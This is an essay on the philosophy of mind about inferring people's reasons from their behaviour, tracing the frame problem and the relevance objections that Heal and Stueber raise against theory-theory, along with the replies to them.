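# Inferring Human Reasons from Behaviour and the Problem of Relevance

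## Goals, reasons and the problem of relevance

People explain one another's conduct by naming reasons. A neighbour took an umbrella because she expected rain; a colleague left early because his daughter was ill. Philosophers and psychologists use the terms *mindreading* and *theory of mind* for attributing beliefs, desires, goals or reasons to someone. Much mindreading relies on inference from behaviour. Since around 2000, computer scientists have built systems that attempt something similar, using a record of what people did to estimate what they wanted.

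The philosophers Jane Heal and Karsten Stueber have argued that no theory of mind could enable an observer to infer a person's reasons from behaviour, because any fact may bear on those reasons and no theory tells the observer which facts do. Their argument resembles the frame problem in artificial intelligence, which researchers first met when they tried to make programs plan by logic. Both concern the difficulty of determining which facts are relevant, which arises even in ordinary cases.

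A woman is standing at a bus stop. The bus to her destination pulls in and opens its doors, but she doesn't get on. Why did she let it go?

She may be staying off the bus because she is waiting for a friend, thinks the bus is full, has no ticket, or has seen a passenger she would rather avoid. Anyone can think of such reasons in a few seconds, but each depends on further facts. Waiting for a friend explains her conduct if the two agreed to travel together, but not if the friend is already at the other end of the line. A crowded bus is a good reason to wait if another will come in five minutes, but most people would squeeze onto the last bus of the night. Having no ticket matters if the driver doesn't sell them and she minds the risk of a fine. If she is avoiding a passenger, she must have recognised him through the window and have some history with him, such as an unpaid debt. Even then,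 she might board if she were on her way to a hospital.

This list has no obvious end. Even the colour of the bus could matter, if the red buses belong to a company she is boycotting. Whether one fact matters can depend on anything else she believes or values, a claim known as the *holism of relevance*.

### Causes, goals and reasons

The question "why did she let it go?" has different kinds of answers. If she had dozed off on the bench, sleep was a *cause* of her staying, but she had no reason for staying, because she never considered the matter. A *goal* is a state of affairs that a person is trying to bring about, such as arriving together with her friend. A *motivating reason* is the consideration she acted on, for instance that her friend will reach the stop in five minutes.

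One goal can go with many reasons. A woman who wants a comfortable journey may let a bus go because it is full, because its heating has failed or because a school party is on board. An observer who has correctly identified her goal may therefore still not know why she let the bus leave. A motivating reason also does not have to be true. If she let the bus go because she thought it was full, "the bus is full" correctly gives her reason even if the upper deck was empty. She may have other reasons on which she does not act. If she has no ticket and has also spotted a man she owes money to, but stays only because of the man, the missing ticket is a good reason for staying but not the reason she stayed.

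Philosophers disagree about whether a motivating reason is a kind of cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), many philosophers who hold that mindreading uses a theory treat reasons as causes that an observer infers. The distinction drawn above requires only that many causes of behaviour, such as sleep, are not anyone's reason for acting, so it does not depend on how that dispute is settled.

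There are several accounts of how an observer might work out the goal or reason behind someone's behaviour. According to *theory-theory*, people do this kind of mindreading by applying a body of general knowledge about minds, which they usually hold tacitly. In the bus stop example, the observer would combine a principle such as "people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want" with information about the woman, much as a scientist infers something unobservable from its effects.

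According to *simulation theory*, the observer instead reuses their own thinking. The observer imagines standing at the stop with the woman's beliefs and desires, and finds out what they would decide to do.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of machine learning methods that use an agent's observed behaviour to infer the reward function the agent appears to be pursuing. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how desirable it is for the agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies this function and the system learns how to behave. The inferred reward function is closer to a goal than to a motivating reason.

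### From a problem in logic to a problem about thought

The frame problem began as a technical difficulty in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969). McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a strategy would achieve its goal. The program would need a model of the world that it could use to answer questions. The paper gives a short list of example questions, in which "What does he want?" comes directly after "What is 3 + 3?".

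McCarthy and Hayes ran into this problem when they tried to prove that a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it will get into conversation. Their premises did not guarantee that the caller still had a telephone after opening the phone book, or that the other person was still at home, so they had to add those assumptions by hand. With *n* actions and *m* "fluents" (properties that can vary from one situation to the next), a programmer might have to write *mn* statements about what does not change. Twenty actions and fifty fluents could require a thousand such statements.

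An obvious remedy is to assume by default that a property stays as it was unless there is evidence to the contrary. This rule has to allow for exceptions that nobody listed. For example, moving a red object usually leaves it red, but not if it is moved into a pot of blue paint. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed "non-monotonic" logics, in which new information can cancel a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, in its 2016 revision, treats the technical problem as more or less solved.

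A related difficulty in the 1969 paper has been harder to solve. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven ways in which the telephone call might fail. For example, someone may have torn out the page, the caller may be blind, or the telephone company may have printed the wrong number. They remarked that one could keep inventing such obstacles indefinitely. Explanations of behaviour have the same problem. "She is waiting for her friend, so she will let this bus go" holds if nothing unusual happens, but nobody can list everything that would count as unusual.

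Philosophers took over the name and applied it to a wider problem. The best-known statement of it is a story in Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot, R1, has a spare battery on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, and it pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is also on the wagon. R1 knew this but had not concluded that the bomb would come along. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. When the bomb goes off, R1D1 has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third model, R2D1, sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones and ignores the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding to its list of things to ignore, when the bomb explodes.

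R2D1 fails because it has to consider every implication in order to sort them. Dennett's essay also includes a logical version of this point from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. In a deductive system, each added axiom permits more theorems and removes none, so axioms about relevance leave all the unwanted theorems in place and add more about how irrelevant they are. The robot needs to ignore most of its knowledge without first inspecting it.

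Dennett has a good argument against the philosopher James Fetzer, who classed the problem of relevance as the old problem of induction, the problem of what to expect on the basis of past experience. Even if R1D1 knew the exact probability of every effect of its actions, it would still have to pick out the relevant one in time. It would assign a probability of 0.7864 to the wheels making an audible noise and 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon, along with countless other figures, and would have to find the one about the bomb among them. Similarly, an observer at the bus stop could know everything about the woman, down to her shoe size, and still fail to think of the debt.

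### Fodor's claim and the replies to it

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who did much to develop the view that thinking is computation, used the problem of relevance to argue against that view. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he asked how people decide what to believe in general and attributed two properties to the process.

The process is *isotropic*, by which Fodor meant that any belief may turn out to bear on any other. In *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, Chow (2013) gives the example of a football result that bears on a seemingly unrelated question, whether there is beer in a friend's fridge, because the friend's favourite team played and the friend drinks heavily whenever it wins. The process is also *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that beliefs are tested against the evidence together rather than one by one. How well supported a belief is depends on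 the whole system it belongs to, for instance on how simple that system would be with the belief added. At the bus stop, isotropy means that the colour of the bus could be relevant. The Quinean property means that no local check can settle how believable the story about the debt is, since this depends on how the story fits with everything else the observer believes.

Some mental processes draw on so little information that they hardly face a problem of relevance. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to a person who has measured them, because vision does not draw on what the person knows. General thinking is not limited in this way. Fodor argued that computation responds only to the local form of symbols, whereas relevance and simplicity depend on a whole body of belief. He concluded that computational psychology had no prospect of explaining general thinking.

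Few have agreed with Fodor entirely. Carruthers (2003), in *On Fodor's Problem*, sees no reason in principle why the problem can't be solved, though he does not claim to have a detailed solution. Samuels (2010), in *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance*, argues that some of the objections should worry only someone who greatly overestimates what humans can do, and that others misdescribe what the computational view commits its defenders to. He regards the rest as hard research questions that any account of thought has to answer. He also appeals to heuristics, shortcuts that often find a good part of what is relevant but are not guaranteed to. His model is internet search engines, which go through billions of pages in a fraction of a second.

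Chow accepts that heuristics can reduce the amount of searching, but denies that this explains why people so often consider the right things. A search engine quickly finds every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but it does not work out that those were the things to look for. When defenders of heuristics point to successful programs, Chow answers that the programmers had already determined which information was relevant to each task. This reply is fair for the programs Chow had in mind in 2013, whose methods people had designed for the purpose. It may hold for some systems that learn from data what matters and not for others.

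Chow is less worried about relevance than Fodor is. According to Chow, people do not make sure that they have considered everything relevant, and outside science and philosophy they rarely try. They get by because their memory is well organised, much as a reader can find a Sherlock Holmes story in a large bookcase if someone has shelved the books by author. This is plausible, but it does not explain how memory becomes so well organised, and Chow offers only a suggestion about that.

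### Worlds with the relevant features picked out in advance

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley and a critic of AI from the 1960s on, described how programmers avoided the problem of relevance without solving it. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), he recounts that programmers in the 1960s and early 1970s worked in "micro-worlds", artificial situations in which they had decided beforehand which few features could matter. They expected their techniques to carry over to everyday knowledge, but the techniques did not.

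Minsky proposed representing everyday knowledge as stored descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, each with the facts that normally matter there. Dreyfus objected that a program must first recognise which situation it is in. To do that, it needs another stored description of which facts are relevant to recognising situations, and this leads to a regress. The regress does not prove that the approach is impossible, since some cue might trigger the right description without further reasoning, though with occasional mistakes. The remark about micro-worlds is harder to answer. Suppose a designer builds a model of bus passengers that can register only crowding, waiting time and fares. The model may predict very well who boards, but no amount of observation will lead it to the conclusion that the woman is avoiding someone, because nothing in it represents the people on the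 bus.

Fodor's "fridgeon" example makes the choice of features look even less neutral. He defines every particle as a fridgeon whenever his fridge is switched on, so flipping the switch changes a fact about every particle in the universe. The assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged holds only for someone who has already chosen sensible properties to count and left out ones like being a fridgeon.

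### What a system would have to solve

So far, the word "relevance" has referred to several problems. One is *search*, or how to find relevant information without going through everything. R1D1 ran out of time, and a faster machine or a better index would have helped it.

Judging *what counted as a reason for this agent* is a separate problem that unlimited time would not solve. Chow uses the term "objective relevance" for cases where one thing bears on another regardless of what anyone thinks, as the motions of objects on earth bore on the motions of the planets before Newton noticed. An explanation of conduct depends instead on what the agent took to be relevant. If the woman is superstitious and the bus is a number 13, the number may fully explain what she does, even though it has no effect on her journey. Faulty brakes would matter a great deal to her journey, but they explain nothing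 about her conduct if she doesn't know about them. An observer who is excellent at judging objective relevance could therefore still misjudge her reasons.

Another problem is *underdetermination*, where several explanations fit all the observed behaviour equally well. The observer may have thought of both the missing ticket and the man on the bus, and may be right that either would have mattered to her, but she stands still in both cases. Further observation might distinguish the two explanations, for example if she also lets the next bus go and the man is not on it, but it might not.

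Claims made in favour of a system that infers goals or reasons need similar care. One such claim is that the system has *no explicit theory of relevance*, meaning no finite set of general principles stating which considerations matter in which circumstances. This is often true but shows little, because it is also true of the model of bus passengers just described, whose designer simply picked three features.

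A bolder claim is that the system *need not solve the relevance problem*. The task may be so narrow that the problem never comes up, or rough success may be good enough, as Chow thinks it is for people most of the time. Whether the claim is true depends on the task. The model of bus passengers may be all that a transport company needs to plan its timetable, but useless to a friend who wonders why the woman arrived late.

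The boldest claim is that the system *solves the problem by learning*, meaning that experience has taught it which facts matter, including facts that no designer singled out. Dreyfus found no such learning in a program that played a computer game about penguins and blocks of ice, because everything that could matter in the game was there from the start and the program had no way to learn that something new mattered. Good predictions on a narrow task cannot establish the claim, since such a task may not require the system to learn which facts matter. Better evidence would come from cases like the man on the bus, where the system takes account of a decisive fact that nobody had marked as important.

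## The argument that no theory of mind can settle what is relevant

Heal's case against theory-theory began with *Replication and Functionalism* (1986, reprinted 2003), in which she contrasted two strategies for understanding other people. Observers using the *functional* strategy treat people as complex objects, like stars or geological formations, and form hypotheses about the hidden causes of their behaviour. In the *replicative* strategy, which Heal argued people actually use, observers work through the other person's thinking themselves. In later essays she added an argument about relevance. She argued that a theory good enough for the functional strategy would have to cover what follows from any combination of beliefs and desires, and that it is hard to believe anyone has such a theory.

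### From a general law to a particular prediction

Everyone knows that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, Heal (1994) is willing to count this as theoretical knowledge, along with a grasp of general notions such as perception and feeling. She distinguishes this knowledge from knowing what a person who believes *p*, *q* and *r* and wants *s* will do.

The difference shows up as soon as someone tries to apply a general law. One such law might be:

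> If a person wants G and believes that doing A will bring about G, then, other things being equal, the person does A.

The letters can stand for anything, so the law covers every belief and desire. The woman at the bus stop wants to reach her destination and believes that the bus will take her there. According to the law, she will board if other things are equal. They are not equal if her friend will arrive in five minutes, or if a man she owes money to is sitting by the door, but they probably are if the friend will arrive in three hours. Anyone who applies the law has to know this already, because the law doesn't include it.

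Heal did not present her argument as a list of premises. Put together from her essays of 1986, 1994 and 1996, it goes roughly as follows:

1. To predict what someone will think or do, an observer has to know what that person's particular beliefs and desires will lead to. General truths about belief and desire are not enough.
2. What they will lead to depends on their content, meaning what they are about, and on a background of other beliefs and values that has no fixed limits.
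3. A theory that delivered such predictions would therefore need principles for finding the relevant part of the background. It would have to contain a solution to the frame problem.
4. Ordinary people do not have such a theory, even tacitly.
5. Ordinary people nevertheless often predict one another's thoughts correctly, and they can take account of relevant background when they think about a subject themselves.
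6. So they work out another person's thoughts by thinking about the subject matter of those thoughts.

Heal uses "the frame problem" to mean the wider problem of relevance, as her reference to Dennett's essay about the robots indicates. Fodor's version is wider still, and Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, call it the loosest reinterpretation.

Heal's conclusion is about what ordinary people do in ordinary life, and it is weaker than the claim that no theory could settle what is relevant. She suggests that a full defence of simulation may include the claim that no theory of this specific kind is humanly knowable, but says she will not try to establish it. She has some sympathy for the even stronger view that thoughts by their nature resist any complete scientific theory, but does not think she has made it plausible. She leaves open whether someone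 might one day think about other people's thoughts in a different way.

### Testing the premises

Theory theorists can accept that general truths are not enough, since they have always held that mental states interact and that an observer needs to know how. The dispute starts with the claim that the relevant background has no fixed limits.

That claim is convincing for the woman at the bus stop, but less so for a man who pushes a banknote under a ticket window. Almost anyone can predict that he expects a ticket and some change, without knowing much else about him. Heal complains that theory theorists choose trivial and schematic examples, which hide the difficulties of real inference. The complaint is reasonable, but routine cases make up much of daily life, and a modest theory might handle them well. The holism of relevance implies only that any fact *can* matter. To show that people need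 more than a modest theory, Heal also has to assume that they cope well when an unusual fact does matter.

How well people understand one another is an empirical question. In *Understanding Other Minds from the Inside*, Heal (1998) finds it remarkable how successfully people adjust their expectations of others across an immense variety of circumstances. Heal also admits that other people are often hard to understand, and that people reason with limited memory and attention and make systematic mistakes. A theory of what people know about minds would need to match only this uneven performance, which makes the theorist's task easier. The task is still hard, because the theory would have to predict which considerations occur to a person.

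The premise that a theory of mind would have to contain a solution to the frame problem is true if the theory works on its own. But an observer could apply the law about wants and beliefs, and then use ordinary knowledge of buses, friends and debts to judge whether other things are equal. The psychological part of this procedure needs no principles of relevance, because the observer's general thinking determines what is relevant.

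Heal would say that this observer supports her view. She defines theory-theory as the view that the ability to think about thoughts is separable from the ability to think about their objects. On that view, knowing about bank rates helps no more in dealing with someone's thoughts about bank rates than in dealing with babies. A theory theorist who lets the observer draw on knowledge of bank rates has given up the separation. Many people would still call the resulting account a theory, so the disagreement is partly about the word "theory". Heal has shown that general psychological laws must be heavily supplemented by thinking about the world.

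The most doubtful premise is that ordinary people lack the required theory. Heal supports it by pointing out that her opponents must believe both that the frame problem has a solution someone could grasp and state in finite form, and that everyone already knows this solution tacitly, having learned it in early childhood. Yet those who have tried to give theoretical accounts of inference and decision have run into the frame problem.

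This counts against theory-theory without refuting it. Children speak grammatically long before they could state a rule of grammar, and many philosophers and linguists credit them with tacit knowledge of the rules. So the difficulty of stating a theory is weak evidence that nobody uses it. Heal partly anticipates this comparison. She insists that tacit knowledge must amount to more than the ability to do the thinking, or else the theory theorist has explained nothing. Whether people meet this condition depends on what tacit knowledge is, and under some definitions even a simulation would count as applying a theory.

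In her 1998 essay, Heal relies more on economy. A theory that captured everything people can do in this area would be enormous. Someone who simulates another person's thinking needs only a similar mind and a way to make it work in parallel, without representing how it works. This makes simulation the more attractive hypothesis but does not prove it, since people do sometimes store large amounts of information.

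### Thinking about the same subject matter

The positive half of Heal's argument rests on a point about what it is to understand a subject. In her example, an investment expert called Charles learns that the base rate (the interest rate that guides other rates in the economy) will rise, and infers that share prices will fall. Heal observes that he must also be able to wonder what would happen *if* the base rate rose, and to conclude that share prices would fall. It is hard to imagine a normal person who can plan for hypothetical rain or house purchases, and can reason about actual changes in the base rate, but could not reason about a hypothetical one. Heal takes thinking about what is merely possible to be an extension of thinking about what is actual.

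She then extends the point to other people's thoughts. Suppose an observer doubts that the rate will rise but knows that Charles expects it to. The observer asks what would follow if it did rise, concludes that share prices would fall, and attributes that belief to Charles. The observer has been thinking about interest rates throughout and has used no principle about the minds of investors. Heal calls thinking about the same subject matter as another person *co-cognition*. She holds that thinking about others' thoughts requires co-cognition "in usual and central cases", and that this is an a priori truth, which needs no experiment to establish it.

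Co-cognition would explain why an observer does not need a separate theory of what Charles will find relevant. If oil prices or an election would come to Charles's mind, they come to the observer's mind too, through the observer's own understanding of the economy. How people identify the relevant facts in their own thinking is a further question.

In *Rethinking Co-Cognition*, the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich (1998), who had defended theory-theory against simulation, replied that the thesis was too vague to assess. They asked what "requires" means, how much an observer has to know about a subject to co-cognise, and which cases are central. They argued that the thesis is false on the stronger readings, and that on a weak reading it is true but nobody has ever denied it.

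Their counterexample involves Pam, who belongs to an invented New Age religion, and Jack, an atheist who finds its vocabulary meaningless. Jack hears that Pam believes their acquaintance Sam's karma has undergone "prigilation", a spirit called a kong has been "debinating" Sam from a hostile bekong, and the bekong is trying to undermine his "Clear". Jack cannot tell from this whether Pam also believes that Sam will lose his Clear. He then learns that Pam believes prigilation leaves a person no longer "karmafied", and that kongs do not debinate people who are not karmafied. She also believes that only his kong can debinate someone in Sam's position, and that a hostile bekong succeeds against anyone who is not being debinated. Jack can now work out that, on Pam's view, Sam has lost his kong's help, no other help is available and the bekong will succeed. He correctly concludes that Pam expects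 Sam to lose his Clear, although he cannot think any of her thoughts himself.

The example refutes the claim that nobody can reason about another person's thoughts without understanding their subject matter. It is a much weaker objection to the argument about relevance, because Jack's informant gave him exactly the four beliefs the conclusion required. If Jack had been told everything Pam believes about kongs, along with her views on Sam's honesty and the date of the next festival, he would have had to pick out those four himself. He would also have had no way to tell whether some unmentioned fact would make Pam hesitate. Someone who shared her religion would have a much better chance of doing both.

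Nichols and Stich also correct Heal's claim that co-cognition works because people are minimally rational, in the sense that their thoughts follow real connections between things. Two followers of the same false religion can predict each other's religious thoughts very well, even though those thoughts follow no real connections. To do this they need shared beliefs, which may be false. The same is true of judgements of relevance. If the woman lets a bus go because it is a number 13, a superstitious observer will probably think of this reason sooner than a sensible one.

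### From behaviour back to thoughts

All the examples so far begin with thoughts the observer already knows about. Heal chose this starting point deliberately in *Simulation, Theory and Content* (1996, reprinted 2003), where she sets aside how people infer thoughts from behaviour as an importantly different question. She also limits her claim to the content of mental states, and says simulation is much less clearly relevant to their other aspects.

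Heal's 1998 essay separates four questions an observer may ask about a person: how her surroundings will affect her mind, what further thoughts her present thoughts will lead to, what movements her thoughts will produce, and which thoughts lay behind something she has already done. Heal thinks that simulation is best suited to the second. The fourth is harder on every account of mindreading, because many explanations fit the same behaviour. A theory theorist cannot just look up the answer in the theory, and a simulation theorist cannot just simulate, since the observer does not yet know what to feed into the simulation. Both still have to say how the observer comes up with possible explanations and chooses between them.

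Heal's argument therefore does not apply directly to the observer at the bus stop, who starts from behaviour, but it does apply to part of the observer's task. Once the observer has thought of the debt as an explanation, they can ask the kind of question Heal discusses, which is whether a person in debt to a passenger would let the bus go. The answer depends on how large the debt is, how late she is and much else. But the observer must first think of the debt. Even a complete theory of what beliefs and desires lead to would not help with that unless the observer could also use it to reason backwards from an action to its likely sources.

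### Stueber's two arguments

Stueber's *Rediscovering Empathy* (2006) is closer to the problem of explaining a past action. He distinguishes *basic empathy*, by which people recognise more or less directly that someone is angry or is reaching for a cup, from *reenactive empathy*, by which they think through another person's situation to see which thoughts would count as reasons in it. He holds that understanding people as rational agents requires reenactive empathy. He draws on Heal and on R. G. Collingwood, a philosopher who held that historians must rethink the thoughts of the people they study.

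In a review of *Rediscovering Empathy*, the philosopher Janet Levin explains Stueber's *argument from contextuality*. A reason is more than a cause, because it makes sense to ask whether it was a good one. Rules of deduction, induction and practical reasoning determine what a person may infer from her beliefs, but not which of those beliefs she should use on a given occasion. That depends on what she takes to be important and on her other beliefs and values, and an observer who does not know these things will not understand her thoughts as reasons. Stueber identifies the problem of working out which beliefs are relevant as the frame problem, and concludes that an observer can solve it only by imagining being in her position and judging what matters there.

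At the bus stop, the woman may reason from "this bus goes to my destination" to "I should board". She may also reason from "my friend is on her way and we agreed to travel together" to "I should wait". Both pieces of reasoning are in order, and neither is logically better. Decision theory does not settle which considerations are relevant either. Its rule is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Someone must 
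first decide which outcomes to include, and the rule does not specify whether the friend's disappointment should be one of them.

Stueber is right that formal rules do not settle what is relevant, but this does not establish his conclusion, because a theory of mind may contain principles that are not formal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, the most plausible view is that reenactment is necessary, "given our persistent inability to solve the frame problem". This version of the argument depends on our failure so far, so it would be much weaker if someone found another way to identify what a person treats as relevant.

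Stueber's *argument from indexicality* concerns the word "I". Suppose Linda criticises Bill Clinton because she believes that he had an affair. This belief can be her reason only if she takes it to be her own. If she merely noticed that Linda believes it, without realising that she is Linda, she would have no reason to criticise anyone. Stueber infers that an observer can understand how the belief could be Linda's reason only by entertaining it in imagination and identifying with it as if it were the observer's own.

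Levin denies that reasons work like this. Asked why she criticised Clinton, Linda would normally answer "because he had an affair", which is a statement about Clinton and does not mention her own mind. She might cite her belief later, if she had come to doubt the story. She would then only need to know that she once accepted the claim and that it played a part in her reasoning, and an observer can know both of these things about her. This reply is strong because, although Linda has to treat the belief as her own, it does not follow that the observer must.

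### Would approximate principles be enough?

Levin answers the argument from contextuality by proposing a kind of theory that Stueber overlooks. There may be principles, even if only approximate, about which features of a situation stand out to people with certain interests and values. One might be that people avoid those they owe money to, and another that people who have agreed to travel with someone will wait a few minutes for them. An observer who knew these principles and a person's values could work out her reasons without reenactment. Levin adds that if reenactment produces accurate predictions, people must have enough in common for such principles to exist, and she sees no reason why a theory could not in principle include them. Reenactment would then be useful for finding reasons, but not essential.

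Accurate predictions may not lead to usable principles. In her 1998 essay, Heal imagines someone who wants to know how a new cholesterol-lowering drug will affect another person, and who finds out by taking a dose. If this works, it is because the two bodies are alike. The experimenter need not know any physiology, and even the best physiologist alive may be unable to state the regularity that both bodies follow. Similarly, successful reenactment shows that two people find similar things relevant, but not that a manageable set of principles describes what they find relevant. Levin claims only that such principles could be available in principle, and Stueber's argument does not rule that out.

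Approximate principles also have exceptions. The woman may board despite the debt because she has the money in her pocket today, or because her mother is in hospital. A defender of Stueber could say that somebody has to judge when an exception applies, and that this brings back the relevance problem. If this objection means that a theory must never be wrong, it also rules out reenactment, which goes wrong too. An observer who has never worried about money may imagine being in her position for a long time without thinking of the debt. A twentieth-century reader who tries to think like a medieval knight will fail without a good deal of information about knighthood. Deciding between the two methods would require comparing how often each fails and in which cases. Neither Levin's objection nor Stueber's argument includes such a comparison.

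Levin's proposal faces a more serious difficulty when the observer has only behaviour to go on. The principles apply only once the observer knows the person's interests and values, which Levin concedes may be hard to determine. At the bus stop, these are part of what the observer is trying to find out. If the woman stays put, she may care a lot about her friend and little about being late, or she may care about neither and simply dislike crowds. Each set of values, combined with Levin's principles, yields a different reason for the same behaviour.

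Stueber also responds to the charge that reenactment is merely useful. The charge goes back to Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science who held that explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected under some general law. Hempel allowed that empathy may suggest an explanation, but denied that it can justify one. Stueber grants that explanations of action rely on generalisations about belief and desire, but replies that these do not establish that a particular belief was the person's reason for a particular action. To establish that, he argues, the observer must be sensitive to which of the person's other beliefs are relevant. Levin thinks that principles of salience could supply this sensitivity too. However, Levin has not shown that such principles are available, and Stueber has not shown that they are impossible.

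Levin also notices that Stueber's conclusion varies in strength. Stueber sometimes calls reenactment central to understanding others, sometimes the default method, and sometimes essential. His arguments support the weaker descriptions quite well, but only the claim that reenactment is essential would rule out a theory of relevance.

### Knowing the person's story

Daniel Hutto, who holds that people learn to understand reasons through stories, raises a different objection. In *Understanding reasons without reenactment* (2012), a comment on an article by Stueber, he argues that in ordinary cases knowing a person's narrative is often enough to understand their reasons, and that Stueber has yet to produce a compelling case in which it is not. Suppose a colleague explains that the woman and her friend have travelled to work together every day since the friend's accident, and that the friend had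 just texted to say she was running late. Most listeners will immediately understand why the woman let the bus go, and they do not seem to need to imagine standing at the stop.

Stueber could reply, using his argument from contextuality, that understanding the story requires seeing which of its events gave the woman a reason. If the colleague also mentions that it was a Tuesday and that the woman was wearing a new coat, the listener ignores both details without effort. Stueber can say that the listener does so by tacitly taking up the woman's point of view. Hutto can answer that the listener recognises a familiar kind of story, in which people wait for their friends. The example doesn't favour either description.

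The colleague's story is easy to follow partly because the colleague has already decided what to put in it. Hutto's point is therefore strongest when someone who knows the person gives an account of what happened. An observer who sees only a woman and a departing bus has to decide which of countless facts belong in a story. Knowing many familiar stories would help, but the observer would still need to recognise which one fits her situation. Dreyfus raised this difficulty about Minsky's stored descriptions of typical situations.

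### Actions that are hard to reenact

Stueber's account has trouble with some intentional actions. Suppose a woman who hates her rival gouges holes in the rival's photograph. She does not believe that this will hurt anyone, and she may have no further aim. In *Empathy for a reason?* (2021), Celine Boisserie-Lacroix and M. Inchingolo use such emotional actions to argue that Stueber's account is too narrow. They call his kind of reenactment *agential empathy*, since it reconstructs the reasons of a rational agent, and contrast it with *experiential empathy*, which means imagining how the other person's experience feels. They argue that an observer who leaves out how hatred feels will not properly understand the woman's action. They add that experiential empathy can be valuable even when it does not explain anyone's reasons, because it gives insight into what someone is going through.

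Other philosophers hold that the woman does have a reason, though an unusual one, because damaging the photograph symbolically satisfies her wish to harm her rival. Whoever is right, an observer who expects every deliberate action to rest on a belief about how to achieve something will be tempted to invent such a belief. The observer might decide that she wanted her rival to find the photograph.

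School shootings pose a different problem for reenactment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on empathy describes how readers of a killer's manifesto may learn his motives and still fail to grasp how they could be anyone's reasons for such an act. They fall back on a detached explanation, such as that isolated or depressed people sometimes behave in this way. Here a generalisation explains something about the act after reenactment has failed. Stueber could reply that the generalisation gives a cause and not a reason. If he also says that nothing counts as understanding a reason unless the observer can reenact it, his thesis becomes true by definition. A theory might then correctly identify which considerations moved the killer, and Stueber would only be refusing to call that understanding.

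### Impossible, impractical or merely not what people do

The claim that no theory can settle what is relevant could mean that such a theory is impossible, that it is possible but too large or complicated for anyone to learn or write down, or that people do not use one.

Heal's 1994 essay supports the claim about what people do, and her remarks about the frame problem make it reasonable to suspect that the theory would be impractical. But she says she is not arguing that such a theory would be impractical or impossible. Stueber's word "essential" suggests that it is impossible, but his appeal to an unsolved problem could show at most that no one has found an adequate theory so far.

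Simulation theorists disagree about what evidence is relevant even to the claim about what people do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), Alvin Goldman, an early defender of the view, treats it as a hypothesis in cognitive science that experiments could overturn. Heal holds that we can know a priori that simulation plays a substantial role in everyday understanding. In 1994, however, she allowed that empirical studies could support her view and said she did not want to rely on a sharp line between conceptual and empirical questions. Her a priori case is most convincing for the modest point that a person who understands a subject can use that understanding to follow someone else's thoughts about it. How often people do this, and how often they use rules of thumb or stories instead, seems to be a question for psychologists.

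Nobody has proved that settling what is relevant is impossible, and there is a simple reason to doubt that such a proof exists for *systems* that judge relevance. People are finite, and they sometimes correctly work out why a stranger let a bus go by, so a finite system can judge relevance at least some of the time. This leaves open whether a finite set of general principles could do the same, because a brain may respond to relevant facts without containing principles that describe them.

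The distinction matters for machines that infer what people want. A program that reliably identified people's reasons using rules its designers wrote would refute the claim that a theory of relevance is impractical. If the program instead learned to do this from examples, and nobody could extract a set of principles from it, Heal could accept the result without changing her view, since her claim was about how ordinary people understand one another. But Stueber would have to say either that the program reenacts human thinking in some sense, or that it finds people's reasons without understanding them as reasons.

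## Whether simulation, tacit knowledge or rules of thumb escape the problem

People often judge correctly what mattered to someone else without being able to explain how. They may be reusing the judgement they apply to their own affairs, drawing on a tacit theory, or following rough rules that work often enough. If any of these accounts is right, an observer can find the relevant facts without a stated theory of relevance, and a machine might too.

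### Reusing one's own sense of what matters

Robert Gordon, who helped to revive the idea of simulation in 1986, imagined hearing footsteps in his basement and asked himself what he would do. *The Mental Simulation Debate* (Davies 1994) uses this example to introduce simulation theory. Gordon has to pretend that there are footsteps, but he already believes that such a sound would be unlikely without an intruder and that an intruder would be frightening. His other beliefs also stay in place, and his ordinary thinking brings up the ones relevant to the noise.

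An observer can do the same on another person's behalf, after pretending to have that person's beliefs and desires.

In *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1995) criticise simulation theory, but they accept an example from the psychologist Paul Harris that shows why the method is economical. Simulation leaves one ability to explain, instead of one for making judgements and another for predicting other people's. Suppose someone has to predict which sentences other English speakers will call ungrammatical. The obvious way is to read each sentence and notice whether it sounds wrong. It would be odd to suppose that they have a second grammar just for predicting other people's reactions. Similarly, an observer who can tell when a debt would affect their own plans may not need separate knowledge of when debts affect other people's.

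### Choosing what to simulate

Every action has many true descriptions, but only a few help to explain it. An observer who starts from behaviour must therefore first find a description that does. In 2001 the philosopher William Wilkerson argued that much of the work of understanding people goes into this step, before any simulating or theorising begins.

The woman at the bus stop is letting a bus go by. She is also standing still, staying in the shade and remaining within sight of the café across the road. An observer who starts from "she is letting the bus go by" will imagine not boarding and think of crowds and fares. One who starts from "she is staying within sight of the café" will wonder who is in the café. Neither simulation would show that the other description was a better starting point. Wilkerson concluded that finding the right description takes extensive knowledge of the person's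 physical, social and cultural world.

This is a good objection to the idea that simulation alone takes an observer from behaviour to reasons, and it applies equally to theory-theory. It is weaker against Heal, who begins with thoughts the observer already knows about. A simulation theorist could also reply that an observer's own sense of what matters guides what they see. Someone who takes the bus every day notices that the woman has missed her bus, rather than that she is in the shade. That is plausible, but then the observer's habits of noticing pick out what is relevant, and imagining being the woman contributes nothing to that.

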